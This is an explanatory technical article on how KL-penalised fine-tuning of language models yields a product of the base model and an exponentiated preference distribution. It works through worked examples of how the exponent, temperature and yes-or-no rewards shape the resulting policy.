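# Multiplying a pretrained model by a preference distribution: product-of-experts policies and the role of temperature

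## Base models, preference scores and multiplied distributions

A product-of-experts policy is a probability distribution over the responses that a language model can give to a prompt. For each response it multiplies two quantities: the response's probability under a pretrained model, and a term that is larger the better people like the response. In symbols,

π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · q(y|x)^λ

where x is the prompt, y a possible response, p the pretrained model, q the preference term, and λ the power that sets how much the preference term counts. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing every product by their total makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula matters in practice because a standard way of fine-tuning chatbots, which maximises a reward while penalising departures from the pretrained model, has a distribution of exactly this form as its ideal result. Researchers disagree about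 what the pretrained factor is for. Some treat it as prior knowledge that the preference term updates, some as a guard against errors in the preference term, and some would rather it had no influence among responses that are equally good.

### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of those before it:

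p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

If "Paris" has probability 0.6 as the first token after a question about the capital of France, and the end marker has probability 0.5 after "Paris", then the one-word response has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

So the model is an ordinary probability distribution over complete responses, but the set of responses is immense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens. Drawing a response from p takes little compute, and so does computing p(y|x) for a given response, but summing over all responses is infeasible. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) notes this problem for the total that the product must be divided by. Most of the practical difficulty with product policies comes from that total.

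In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy if the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action, which is how *Beyond RLHF* (2025) defines language models. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, observe that pretraining treats the model as a distribution to fit to human text, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats it as a policy that should earn a high reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts instruction tuning, which adjusts the model's prediction of each next token in example answers, with RLHF, which scores the response as a whole. The base model p is the model RLHF starts from, whether fresh from pretraining or already instruction-tuned.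 Many papers call it the reference model.

### From pairwise choices to a reward

The reward usually comes from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores by assuming that every response has a number r and that

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b)).

Lambert describes exp r as a hidden strength that the observed choices reflect noisily. Dividing top and bottom by exp r(a) shows that the probability depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

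A reward model is a network that estimates r. Engineers commonly build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training minimises −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the annotators' choices. The loss is about 0.05 if the chosen response scores three points higher than the rejected one and about 3.05 if it scores three points lower, so training concentrates on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. Some rewards don't require annotators. For example, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and return 1 or 0.

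Bradley–Terry is a convenient idealisation that gives each response a single score. It therefore cannot represent a cycle in which people choose a over b, b over c and c over a. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limitation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that both of the model's main assumptions, transitivity and dependence on score differences alone, are violated in practice.

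### The preference distribution

Luce's choice rule extends the same idea from two options to any number: a person picks each option with probability proportional to its strength. Offer two responses and the rule is Bradley–Terry. Imagine offering every possible response at once (up to some maximum length, so that the sum is finite) and the rule gives the preference distribution,

q(y|x) = exp r(x,y) / Σ exp r(x,y′),

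where the sum runs over all responses y′.

Nobody ever makes that choice among 10^94 strings, but Dumoulin and colleagues give q a meaning in terms of pairwise comparisons. Suppose that an annotator has an implicit distribution over responses, with better ones more probable, and chooses between any two in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose also that every pair has some chance of being compared. They prove that the standard training loss is then lowest when exp r is proportional to the annotator's distribution, so the reward is the logarithm of that distribution plus a constant. They also ran a small simulation in which the "responses" were numbers between −10 and 10 and the hidden distribution had two humps of different widths. They drew 32,768 random pairs, decided each comparison by Luce's rule, and trained a small network on the outcomes. The exponential of the learned reward,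 once normalised, closely matched the hidden distribution.

The second supposition is hard to satisfy for text. Practitioners commonly draw the pairs for comparison from the pretrained model itself, as the same paper mentions. Annotators then almost never see strings that this model almost never produces, so the reward model's scores for those strings are extrapolations, which still enter q. The paper's experiments also suggest that learning from pairwise choices can go wrong when the annotators hold diverse views and the training procedure assumes a single one.

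q depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model need only rank responses correctly to be useful for later optimisation. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several candidates, but not for a product policy. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but squares every ratio in q, so a response that was 2.7 times as probable as another becomes 7.4 times as probable. Bradley–Terry scores have a natural unit, because a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning a comparison. The 1 and 0 of an automatic check have no such unit, so someone has to decide how large a reward a correct answer should get.

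The literature uses "preference distribution" for two things. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) has a "Conditional Pairwise Preference Distribution", which is the probability that one response beats another in a comparison. *Beyond RLHF* also uses the term for pairwise choices. Dumoulin and colleagues use it for a distribution over responses, and q is of this kind. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the pairwise probabilities are 73% for the first over the second, 73% for the second over the third, and 88% for the first over the third. These probabilities come from separate comparisons, so they need not sum to one. The preference distribution over the three responses is 67%, 24% and 9%.

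### Products and mixtures

Dumoulin and colleagues remark that one could in principle use the annotator's distribution as the policy and stop there. The base model comes in only if one decides to combine the two distributions, and there is more than one way to do that. A mixture averages them; a product multiplies them and rescales. Suppose that there are only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 55%, 5% and 40% under p and 5%, 55% and 40% under q. Then:

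- Mixture, ½p + ½q: A 30%, B 30%, C 40%.
- Product, p · q rescaled: A 13%, B 13%, C 74%.

A response is common in the mixture if either distribution gives it a high probability, but in the product it needs a reasonable probability under both. C therefore gets most of the product's probability, even though neither distribution ranks it first. If B had probability zero under p, the product would never produce it, whatever its probability under q, but the mixture would still produce it more than a quarter of the time.

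Mixtures are also easier to sample than products. One can sample a mixture by tossing a coin to select one of the distributions and drawing from it. The most literal way to sample a product is to draw independently from both distributions repeatedly until the two draws match. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, recommends this method as a way of understanding products but calls it typically very inefficient. If the responses are whole paragraphs, the draws would practically never match.

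### Entropy and KL divergence

Two standard quantities help in describing what a product does to a distribution. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

It is zero when one response has all the probability, and log 4, about 1.39, when four responses share it equally.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

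KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) ).

The KL divergence between π and p is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Exchanging π and p can change its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It averages over responses drawn from the first distribution, so responses that are rare under that distribution barely count.

The order of the two distributions can matter a lot. If p gives two responses 50% each and π gives them 99% and 1%, then KL(π‖p) is 0.64 and KL(p‖π) is 1.61. As the 1% shrinks towards zero, KL(π‖p) never rises above log 2, about 0.69, while KL(p‖π) grows without limit. KL(π‖p) therefore penalises π only modestly for dropping half of what the base model can do, but it is infinite if π ever gives a response that the base model never gives. When π is the policy under training, researchers call KL(π‖p) the reverse KL, which is the usual fine-tuning penalty,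 and KL(p‖π) the forward KL. Fitting a model to data by maximum likelihood, as in pretraining, minimises the forward KL, with the data distribution as the first argument.

### Opinion pools and products of experts

Long before language models existed, statisticians studied how to combine several experts' probabilities for the same event into a single distribution. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the proposed methods. One of these, the logarithmic opinion pool, raises each expert's distribution to a power given by that expert's weight, multiplies the results and rescales, which amounts to taking a weighted average of log probabilities.

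*Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* (Heskes, 1997) derives this pool from KL divergence. The pool is the distribution π that minimizes the weighted sum of KL(π‖expert) over the experts, which is the same direction of divergence as in the fine-tuning penalty. Heskes also proved that the pool's divergence from the truth is never larger than the weighted average of the experts' divergences, and that the improvement over that average increases with the experts' disagreement. His weights sum to one, so the pool is an average, and pooling two identical experts gives the same distribution again.

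Hinton (1999) dropped the averaging in *Products of Experts*. His experts were simple models of data such as images, each with an exponent of one, and he trained them together so that each could supply a constraint that the others lacked. He suggested that, for sentences, one expert could ensure that the tenses agree and another that the subject and verb agree in number. Mixing, he wrote, "always makes distributions vaguer", whereas multiplying can make them much sharper than any single factor. Without averaging, multiplying two identical experts squares the original distribution, so after normalization, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%.

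When a base model is multiplied by a preference distribution, the exponents are 1 and λ. They sum to more than one whenever λ is positive, as they do in Hinton's products of experts, and Wang and colleagues therefore call such combinations "sharpened" opinion pools. Heskes's guarantee does not apply, since its proof needs weights that sum to one. Whether the product is closer to anything worth approximating depends on p and q, and cannot be determined from the mathematics of pooling.

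### Exponents, temperature and notation

Raising a distribution to a power and rescaling changes how peaked it is without changing the order of the responses, as long as the power is positive. Powers above one exaggerate the differences between responses and powers below one flatten them. A power of zero makes all responses equally probable, and as the power grows without limit only the most probable response survives. Temperature is the inverse of the power, so an exponent of 2 is a temperature of ½, and low temperatures mean peaked distributions. (The temperature setting in chatbot software applies the same operation to each token's distribution separately, which in general gives a different distribution over whole responses.)

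Raising the preference term q to the power λ gives a distribution proportional to exp(λr), or exp(r/β) with β = 1/λ. This β is also the weight on the KL penalty in fine-tuning. An exponent can also appear earlier, in the model of how annotators choose. *Beyond RLHF* assumes that people choose between two responses in proportion to the ideal model's probabilities raised to a power γ, typically between 0 and 1. Recovering the ideal model from the reward then requires raising q to the power 1/γ and normalizing. When γ = 1/2, for example, the ideal model is proportional to q².

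| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | prompt and response |
| π(y\|x) | policy: the probability of response y to prompt x |
| p | base model |
| r | reward |
| q | preference distribution, proportional to exp(r) |
| λ | exponent on q |
| α | exponent on p, equal to 1 in standard fine-tuning |
| β = 1/λ | KL coefficient, and the temperature of the preference term |

The papers don't all use β for the same quantity. Dumoulin and colleagues, *Beyond RLHF* and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* use it for the weight on the KL penalty, as in the table. Wang and colleagues do the reverse, using β for the exponent on q and λ for the KL coefficient. A β of 0.1 therefore means an exponent of 10 on the preference distribution in the first three works and 0.1 in the fourth.

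## How the policy changes with the exponent

For a single prompt, standard fine-tuning maximises

J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖p),

where E[r] is the mean reward of responses drawn from π. The KL coefficient β works as a price: with β = 0.5, one unit of KL divergence costs as much as half a point of reward. If π can be any distribution over responses, the problem has an exact solution, which is the product p·q^λ with λ = 1/β. (Training averages J over many prompts. An unrestricted policy can take its best form for each prompt separately, so the prompt x can stay out of the notation.)

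### Deriving the product

Call the candidate solution the target distribution:

target(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Its logarithm is log p + r/β − log Z. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any policy π,

KL(π‖target) = E[log π − log p − r/β + log Z] = KL(π‖p) − E[r]/β + log Z.

The first two terms on the right add up to −J(π)/β. Rearranging,

J(π) = β·[log Z − KL(π‖target)].

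Z does not depend on π, so only the KL divergence from the target varies between policies. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π is the target. The target is therefore the unique maximiser of J, and the maximum value is β log Z.

The target is also the product of experts. The preference distribution q is exp(r) divided by a constant, so q^λ is exp(λr) divided by another constant, which cancels when the product is rescaled to sum to one.

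One can reach the same formula by calculus. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative of J with respect to each probability to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the sum at one. The identity is more useful, because it also covers policies that are not optimal: a policy's J falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the target. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that reward minus penalty is a sensible measure for comparing training methods, since it amounts to a distance from the ideal result. (The β in that paper multiplies the reward, so it is λ here.)

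The identity also holds when only some policies are available, for instance those that a particular network can represent. Among them, the policy with the highest J has the smallest KL(π‖target). *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the result as minimising the divergence from policy to target. The divergence that training minimises is a reverse KL, like the penalty, but it is measured relative to p·q^λ instead of p.

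The formula is much older than language models. Wang and colleagues trace it to information theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, adds a line of work in control theory from the 2000s and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stated it early for language models, describing the target as a Bayesian posterior. Depending on the field, the distribution is called a Gibbs distribution, Boltzmann distribution, softmax policy or tilted distribution.

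### When the product exists

Writing the target as p·q^λ assumes that q is a distribution, which requires the sum of exp(r) over all possible responses to be finite. Text has no natural maximum length, so there are infinitely many possible responses. If r is an automatic check that returns 1 or 0, each response adds at least exp(0) = 1 to the sum. The sum is therefore infinite, and q does not exist as a distribution unless one imposes a maximum length.

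The product can still exist because its total Z weights each string by its base probability, and those probabilities sum to one. Dymetman's exact condition is that the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the base model must be finite, which is always true when the reward has an upper bound. So q^λ can still be used as shorthand for exp(λr), because a product policy uses only the ratios between responses.

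The condition can fail when the reward has no upper bound. Suppose that responses of n tokens have total probability 2^(−n) under the base model, and that a faulty reward gives one point per token. Then Z is the sum of (e^λ/2)^n over all lengths n, which is finite only if λ is below log 2, about 0.69. At λ = 1 there is no best policy, because each extra token adds one point of reward and only 0.69 to the divergence, so J keeps rising as the responses get longer. With such a reward, a best policy exists only if the KL penalty is strong enough, and the strength required depends on how quickly the base model's probabilities fall with length.

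### Four answers at four exponents

A small example makes the effects of λ visible. Suppose that a prompt has four possible answers. A is common and useless, B and C are equally good, and D is the best but also the rarest. The base model and the rewards are

p = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), r = (0, 1, 1, 2).

For λ = 1, multiplying each base probability by exp(r) gives 0.50, 0.82, 0.41 and 0.37. Dividing these by their total, Z = 2.09, gives the policy. The other rows use exp(2r) and exp(4r) in the same way.

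| λ | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL(π‖p) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.25 | 0.52 |

At λ = 1, where β is also 1, the policy in the table has J = 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, which is log 2.09, as the identity requires. The unchanged base model has J = 0.55. A policy that always gives the best answer, D, earns the full two points, but its KL divergence from the base model is −log 0.05, or 3.00, so its J is −1.00, lower than the base model's. At λ = 4, where β is 0.25, always answering D has a higher J than the base model, at 1.25, and the best possible value is 1.29.

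The ratio between any two answers follows a simple rule. Z is the same for both, so it cancels, and

log[π(a)/π(b)] = log[p(a)/p(b)] + λ·[r(a) − r(b)].

The policy's log-odds between two responses are the base model's log-odds plus λ times the reward gap. D starts with a tenth of A's probability, but its reward is two points higher. Its odds relative to A are therefore 0.1·exp(2λ), which is 0.74 at λ = 1, 5.5 at λ = 2 and about 300 at λ = 4. The two are equally likely at λ = 1.15. The same calculation works for two real responses of any length, even though nobody can compute Z for them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) bases its analysis on this ratio and points out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Its example of a weak penalty is β = 0.001, an exponent of 1,000, at which a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies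 the odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

When the reward gap is zero, λ drops out of the rule. B and C have the same reward, so B stays twice as probable as C in every row of the table, even as the penalty weakens. This follows from the structure of the KL divergence. For answers that either pass or fail a check, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the divergence into a term for the overall pass rate, one for the proportions among passing answers, and one for the proportions among failing answers. Changing the proportions within either class increases the divergence without increasing the reward, so the best policy leaves them unchanged. The same reasoning applies to each group of equally rated answers when there are more than two grades.

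In the table, entropy rises from 1.14 at λ = 0 to 1.33 at λ = 1, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four answers, and then falls. It rises at first because the best answer was rare under the base model, so moving probability towards it makes the distribution more even. If A had been the best answer, the distribution would have narrowed from the start. A larger exponent therefore always favours better-rated answers, but whether it makes the policy more or less varied depends on how the base model distributed its probability.

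### How fast reward and divergence grow

As λ increases, the logarithm of each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current mean reward. An answer therefore becomes more likely while its reward is above the mean and less likely once the mean exceeds it. The mean rises with λ, so an answer with an intermediate reward can gain probability at first and lose it later, as B and C do. B's probability rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.39 at λ = 1.15, where the mean reward equals B's reward of one point, and then falls towards zero as D's probability approaches one.

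Weighting these changes by the rewards gives the growth of the mean:

dE[r]/dλ = Σ π(y)·(r(y) − E[r])·r(y) = Var(r),

the variance of the reward under the current policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the result for any bounded reward. The variance is positive unless all answers have the same reward, so a larger exponent always raises the mean. In the example the variance is 0.35, 0.41, 0.38 and 0.13 at the four values of λ. Most of the remaining improvement is already behind by λ = 4, because there is little left for the exponent to sort: 86% of the answers are already D.

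The KL divergence of the product from the base model equals λE[r] − log Z, and the derivative of log Z is E[r]. It follows that

dKL/dλ = λ·Var(r).

The ratio of the two rates is λ, so at the margin each further point of mean reward adds λ units of KL. The first improvements therefore add almost no KL, and later ones add much more. In the example, raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 0.39 points of reward and 0.20 units of KL. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.40 points and 0.60 units, and raising it from 2 to 4 adds 0.51 points and 1.45 units.

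Dymetman shows that the product has the lowest KL divergence from the base model among all distributions with the same mean reward. This follows from the identity, because another policy with the same mean reward and no larger divergence would have a J at least as high, but the maximiser is unique. A mixture that draws from the base model 73% of the time and answers D the other 27% has the same mean reward of 0.94 as the product at λ = 1, but its divergence is 0.33 instead of 0.20. Therefore, as long as the reward is not constant and the mean lies between the base model's and the maximum, fixing the exponent, the mean reward or the KL budget also fixes the other two.

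For small λ the two rates imply a square-root law. The mean reward has risen by about λ·Var and the divergence is about λ²·Var/2, with the variance taken under the base model, so

gain in mean reward ≈ √(2·Var·KL).

The approximation is exact at every λ if the rewards of the base model's responses follow a normal distribution, because tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance. In the four-answer example, it predicts gains of 0.37, 0.75 and 1.25 at λ = 1, 2 and 4, and the true gains are 0.39, 0.79 and 1.30. According to Korbak and colleagues, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that mean reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. Korbak and colleagues list this as a regularity that their own theory had not yet explained. The square-root law at least partly explains it. However, the law describes a series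 of ideal policies with increasing λ, whereas Bai and colleagues measured one network at successive moments of training, and such a network is not guaranteed to pass close to the ideal policies.

### The scale of the reward

The exponent and the reward affect the policy only through their product, λr. Multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so rewards of 0, 10, 10 and 20 with λ = 0.1 give the same result as the λ = 1 row of the table. Two laboratories that both report β = 0.1 may therefore be training towards very different policies if their reward models have different scales. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the policy, just as it doesn't change Bradley–Terry choice probabilities.

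The effect of the exponent also depends on how much the base probabilities differ. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) identify the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards relative to the base probabilities as the main influences on how many good answers the target covers. The base model's probabilities differ by large factors when responses are long. For example, if two 100-token responses have geometric mean token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the first is 1.2^100, or about 80 million, times as probable as the second, a difference of 18.2 in log-odds. If the second response is better by one point, it needs an exponent above 18.2 to become the more probable one. Differences in phrasing that don't matter to readers can easily produce a gap this large.

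Looking at single strings exaggerates the problem, though, because a good idea usually has many wordings. Its total probability in the base model can be substantial even when each wording is extremely improbable. The ratio rule also applies to groups of responses. If the reward is constant within each of two groups, the log-odds between them are their base log-odds plus λ times the reward gap.

### The limits

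At λ = 0 the preference term has no influence, so the policy is the base model. This corresponds to an infinite β, where the penalty for changing the base model's behaviour outweighs any reward. Negative exponents move the policy towards the worst-rated answers. Wang and colleagues allow them for cases in which the reward model is so wrong that its opposite would be a better guide.

As λ grows without limit, all the probability goes to the answers with the highest reward. In the example that is D alone. If several answers share the highest reward, the ratio rule keeps them in their base proportions, so the limit is the base model restricted to its top-rated answers. The divergence from the base model does not grow for ever. It approaches −log of the probability that the base model gave to those answers, which is 3.00 in the example, against 2.25 at λ = 4. (A reward that approaches its upper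 bound without ever reaching it has no top-rated answers, and then no limiting policy exists.)

How quickly does the limit take hold? *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound for the share of the best option, where the options are whole strategies for solving a problem. If the best option has probability p₀ in the base model and leads the next best by at least Δ points, then

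π(best) ≥ p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)·exp(−λΔ)).

For D, with p₀ = 0.05 and a lead of one point, the lower bound on its share is 13% at λ = 1, 28% at λ = 2 and 74% at λ = 4. The true shares are 18%, 42% and 86%. An exponent of 7.5 is enough to guarantee a share of 99%. If the base model gave the best option a probability of only one in a million, an exponent of 18.4 would still be enough. The required exponent grows only logarithmically as the option becomes rarer, so in the ideal solution even very rare options come to dominate at moderate exponents if they have a clear lead in reward.

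Letting λ grow without limit is different from removing the penalty. At β = 0 the objective is the mean reward alone, and Korbak and colleagues stress that its optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, however varied the model was before. If several texts tie for the top score, every distribution over them is equally good, even one that uses only a single text. With any positive penalty, the optimal policy keeps the tied texts in the same proportions as the base model.

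### Yes-or-no rewards

Ties are the normal case when the reward comes from an automatic check, since it can only be 1 or 0. The formulas then become short enough to use by hand. Let A be the pass rate of the base model, that is, the total probability that it gives to correct responses. Dymetman obtains

Z = (1 − A) + A·e^λ,

pass rate of the policy: μ = A·e^λ / (1 − A + A·e^λ),

exponent needed for pass rate μ: λ = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A)/A],

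KL(π‖p) = μ·log(μ/A) + (1 − μ)·log[(1 − μ)/(1 − A)].

The odds of passing are the base odds times e^λ, regardless of how many responses there are, how long they are, or how the base model divides its probability among them.

| Pass rate of the base model | λ for a 90% pass rate | KL at 90% | λ for a 99% pass rate | KL at 99% | Upper limit of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.76 | 6.8 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
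| 50% | 2.2 | 0.37 | 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The same goal of 90% requires a β of 0.23 for the weakest of these base models, 0.46 for the middle one, and no training for the strongest. Dymetman argues from this that β is a poor way to specify what one wants. Its value has no fixed meaning, and an experiment that applies the same β to base models of different strength mixes up the goal and the starting point. He would rather fix the target pass rate and compute β from it. This requires estimating A, which one can do by checking a batch of responses from the base model.

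The difficulty also arises within a single training run, because prompts differ in difficulty and practitioners normally use one β for all of them. With λ = 2.2, a base-model success rate of 50% rises to 90%, 10% rises to 50%, and 1% rises to only 8%. A moderate exponent therefore leaves hard problems mostly unsolved, even if training reaches the ideal policy.

This concern disappears at the weak penalties that some researchers use. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, an exponent of 16 is enough for a pass rate of 90%. With β = 0.001, the exponent is 1,000, and the ideal pass rate is practically 100% for any problem that the base model has a realistic chance of solving. If a trained network still fails such problems, the cause must be the training or the limits of what the network can represent.

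### The filtered model

For a yes-or-no reward, the limiting policy is the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to the responses that pass. It gives each passing response the probability p(y)/A, where A is the base model's total probability of passing, and each failing response zero. In principle, one can sample from it by drawing from the base model until a response passes, which takes 1/A draws on average.

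Suppose that B, C and D all count as correct in the four-answer example. The base pass rate is then 50%, and the filtered model gives B 60%, C 30% and D 10%. At λ = 2.2, the product policy gives A 10%, B 54%, C 27% and D 9%. D never exceeds 10% at any exponent, because the yes-or-no check scores it the same as B and C. Under the graded reward, by contrast, D had 42% of the probability at λ = 2 and 86% at λ = 4.

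Many policies pass every time, and among these the filtered model is the closest to the base model. For any policy π that never fails,

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖filtered) + log(1/A).

The last term is constant, so the divergence from the base model is smallest when π is the filtered model, and the minimum is log(1/A). This also explains the upper limit of KL in the table.

Dymetman proves that the product converges to the filtered model as λ grows, in several senses at once. The probability of every single response converges. So does the whole distribution in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of responses. That difference turns out to equal the policy's failure rate, so at a 99% pass rate the two distributions never disagree by more than one percentage point about anything. (He credits an earlier paper by Kruszewski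 and colleagues with these two results.) The forward divergence converges as well:

KL(filtered‖π) = log(1 + e^(−λ)·(1 − A)/A) = −log μ,

which is 0.105 at a pass rate of 90% and 0.010 at 99%.

In the other direction, the divergence KL(π‖filtered) is infinite at any finite λ, because the policy still gives failing responses some probability while the filtered model gives them none. This is true even at a pass rate of 99.9999%.

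The filtered model gives some responses zero probability, while language models normally give every string a probability above zero. KL(π‖filtered) is therefore infinite for good and bad policies alike, so minimising it can't train a policy towards the filtered model. The usual objective avoids this problem by targeting the product with a finite λ, which gives a response zero probability only if the base model does. Minimising the forward divergence KL(filtered‖π) targets the filtered model directly, but requires samples from that model or a good approximation to them.

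The usual objective favours the filtered model over other policies that are always correct, but the preference can be very weak. Two policies that always pass earn the same reward, so their J values differ only by β times the difference in their KL divergences from the base model. In the example, always answering B has a divergence of 1.20 and the filtered model has 0.69, so at β = 0.001 the filtered model is ahead by about 0.0005 points of reward. An exact maximiser would still choose the filtered model, but Dymetman argues that for networks that cannot represent the target, a small β can instead favour concentration on a few correct answers.

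### Three ways to sharpen a policy

Raising the exponent on q, raising the exponent on p, and lowering the temperature of the finished policy can each make the policy more peaked. These operations are easy to confuse because each raises a distribution to a power, but they have different effects. The four-answer example shows the differences if we start from the λ = 1 policy and separately square q, p, and the finished policy.

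| Operation | Result | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p·q | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Exponent of 2 on q | p·q² | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 1.34 |
| Exponent of 2 on p | p²·q | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Temperature of ½ on the finished policy | p²·q² | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

Doubling the exponent on q moves probability to D, the best answer. Doubling the exponent on p moves it back to A, the most probable answer under the base model. Halving the temperature of the finished policy squares both factors and moves probability to B, which was already the most probable answer under the product. The policy becomes more peaked, but its mean reward falls from 0.94 to 0.91. Taken to the extreme, the three operations end at D, A and B respectively.

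They also differ in their effect on equally good answers, such as B and C. B stays twice as probable as C when only the exponent on q changes, but it becomes four times as probable in the last two rows. An exponent α on the base model raises the base ratio between equally good answers to the power α. At α = 0 the base model has no influence, so B and C are equally probable. Wang and colleagues, who treat both exponents as weights to be fitted, note that a negative α would favour responses that are unlikely under the base model. When α is below one, however, the policy may again fail to exist, because the sum of p^α·exp(λr) over infinitely many strings may be infinite even when the reward is bounded.

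The KL coefficient controls only λ. It leaves α at one, so no choice of β can produce the last two rows. Changing α requires a different objective. Wang and colleagues show that an exponent of α on p is equivalent to adding (α − 1)·log p(y) to the scaled reward λr, which for α above one is a bonus for responses that the base model finds likely. A bonus for entropy, which is common in reinforcement learning, works in the opposite direction. If one adds τ times the entropy of the policy to J, the same derivation as before gives exponents of

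α = β/(β + τ) and λ = 1/(β + τ).

With β = τ = 0.5, for example, the result is √p·q. The exponent on the preference term drops from 2 to 1, and the exponent on the base model is half what it is in standard fine-tuning.

Only two of the three operations are independent, because p^α·q^λ is the same as the product p·q^(λ/α) at a temperature of 1/α. The temperature setting in chatbot software resembles the third operation, but it acts token by token. Lowering it therefore strengthens both the preferences that came from the reward and the base model's remaining preferences among equally good answers.

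## The product as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule has the same form as the product. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed evidence if that possibility holds, and rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret the product as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior over texts and the reward supplying the evidence. In their account, the posterior is the target and fine-tuning approximates it. The KL penalty helps define that target, because without it the objective has a different optimum, which is not a posterior.

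### What a generative model is for

Korbak and colleagues object to reward maximisation as an aim. Even if training explored every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they would not want a model that writes only the single best text, which is what maximisation without a penalty requires. They argue that a generative model should represent a range of texts, whereas a policy in the usual sense only has to choose the best action.

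A reader may well want just one good translation or summary. One response is that a full distribution is useful even then. It lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples. One such method draws several solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer, which gains nothing if the model always writes the same solution. These are good reasons to want variety, but they don't show that the model should keep the base model's proportions.

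They also point out that reward maximisation alone has damaged fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Generative distributional control, which trains a model towards an explicit target distribution using the forward KL, does not maximise reward, yet its results are comparable to those of standard fine-tuning. They conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it matches a target distribution. This evidence is too weak to establish that conclusion, because a perfect reward would give disfluent text a low score. The loss of fluency is therefore as much evidence of faulty rewards or faulty training as of a problem with maximising reward.

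### Conditioning on acceptance

A likelihood needs an event that someone could observe. Korbak and colleagues take one from control as inference, a framework that restates decision problems as problems of inference. Assume that no reward is above zero, and let a response be "acceptable" with probability

P(acceptable | y) = exp r(y).

Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | acceptable) = p(y)·exp r(y) / P(acceptable), with P(acceptable) = Σ p(y)·exp r(y).

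This is the product with λ = 1. Its total Z is now the probability that a random response from the base model is acceptable.

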